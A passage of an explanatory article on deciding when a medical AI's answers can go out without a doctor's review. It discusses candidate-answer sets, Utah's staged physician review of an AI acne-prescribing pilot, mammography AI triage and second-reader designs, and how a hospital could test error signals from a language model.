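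A hospital could use the candidate set instead of the model's choice, releasing an answer only when the set contains a single option. Doctors would receive the other questions along with their candidate answers. But the 90% guarantee is an average over all questions, so fewer than 90% of the single-answer sets could be correct. The hospital would still need to certify the error rate of the answers it released, as with any other threshold.

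### How systems in use bring in a doctor

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review described the pilot's rules that month in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards. After that, a physician reviews only a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

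These stages depend on the number of patients so far, not on how doubtful each prescription is. If physicians find no errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the true average error rate is probably below 3%, at 95% confidence, and after 500 the limit falls to 0.6%. But once the AI can prescribe before a physician reviews the prescription, an unusual patient gets no more protection than a typical one. An error signal could add protection by sending doubtful cases to a physician first.

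Some breast screening programmes have tested AI in real use, with a separate decision for each patient. In *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, Allegretto describes a prospective study in which radiologists read only about a third of the mammograms, after the AI classed the rest as low-risk. The screening found 15% more cancers but also recalled nearly 15% more people for further tests.

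This rule uses the predicted risk of cancer rather than uncertainty. By the formula from Strong's team, predictions of 3% and 97% risk are equally confident, but only the mammogram with a 3% risk could go unread by a radiologist. A pharmacy could similarly release its model's confident "don't give this drug until you have spoken to a pharmacist" but still check an equally confident "this drug is safe", since an error in the second answer is more likely to hurt the patient.

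A more cautious design keeps all the existing checks. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes a commercial AI that worked as an additional reader. After two people had read each mammogram as usual, the AI flagged cases for another look. An AI in this role can't cause a missed cancer by removing a human reading, but it adds to the radiologists' work.

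The breast screening systems read images, and the Utah pilot sets its level of review by patient numbers, so their results provide little evidence about whether token probabilities or activations can safely be used to decide which of a language model's answers a doctor should see. A hospital could test this by having doctors check every answer for a trial period and counting the errors among the answers the signal would have released without review. The doctors would not see deferral messages during this trial, so the hospital would have to measure separately how they respond to them.
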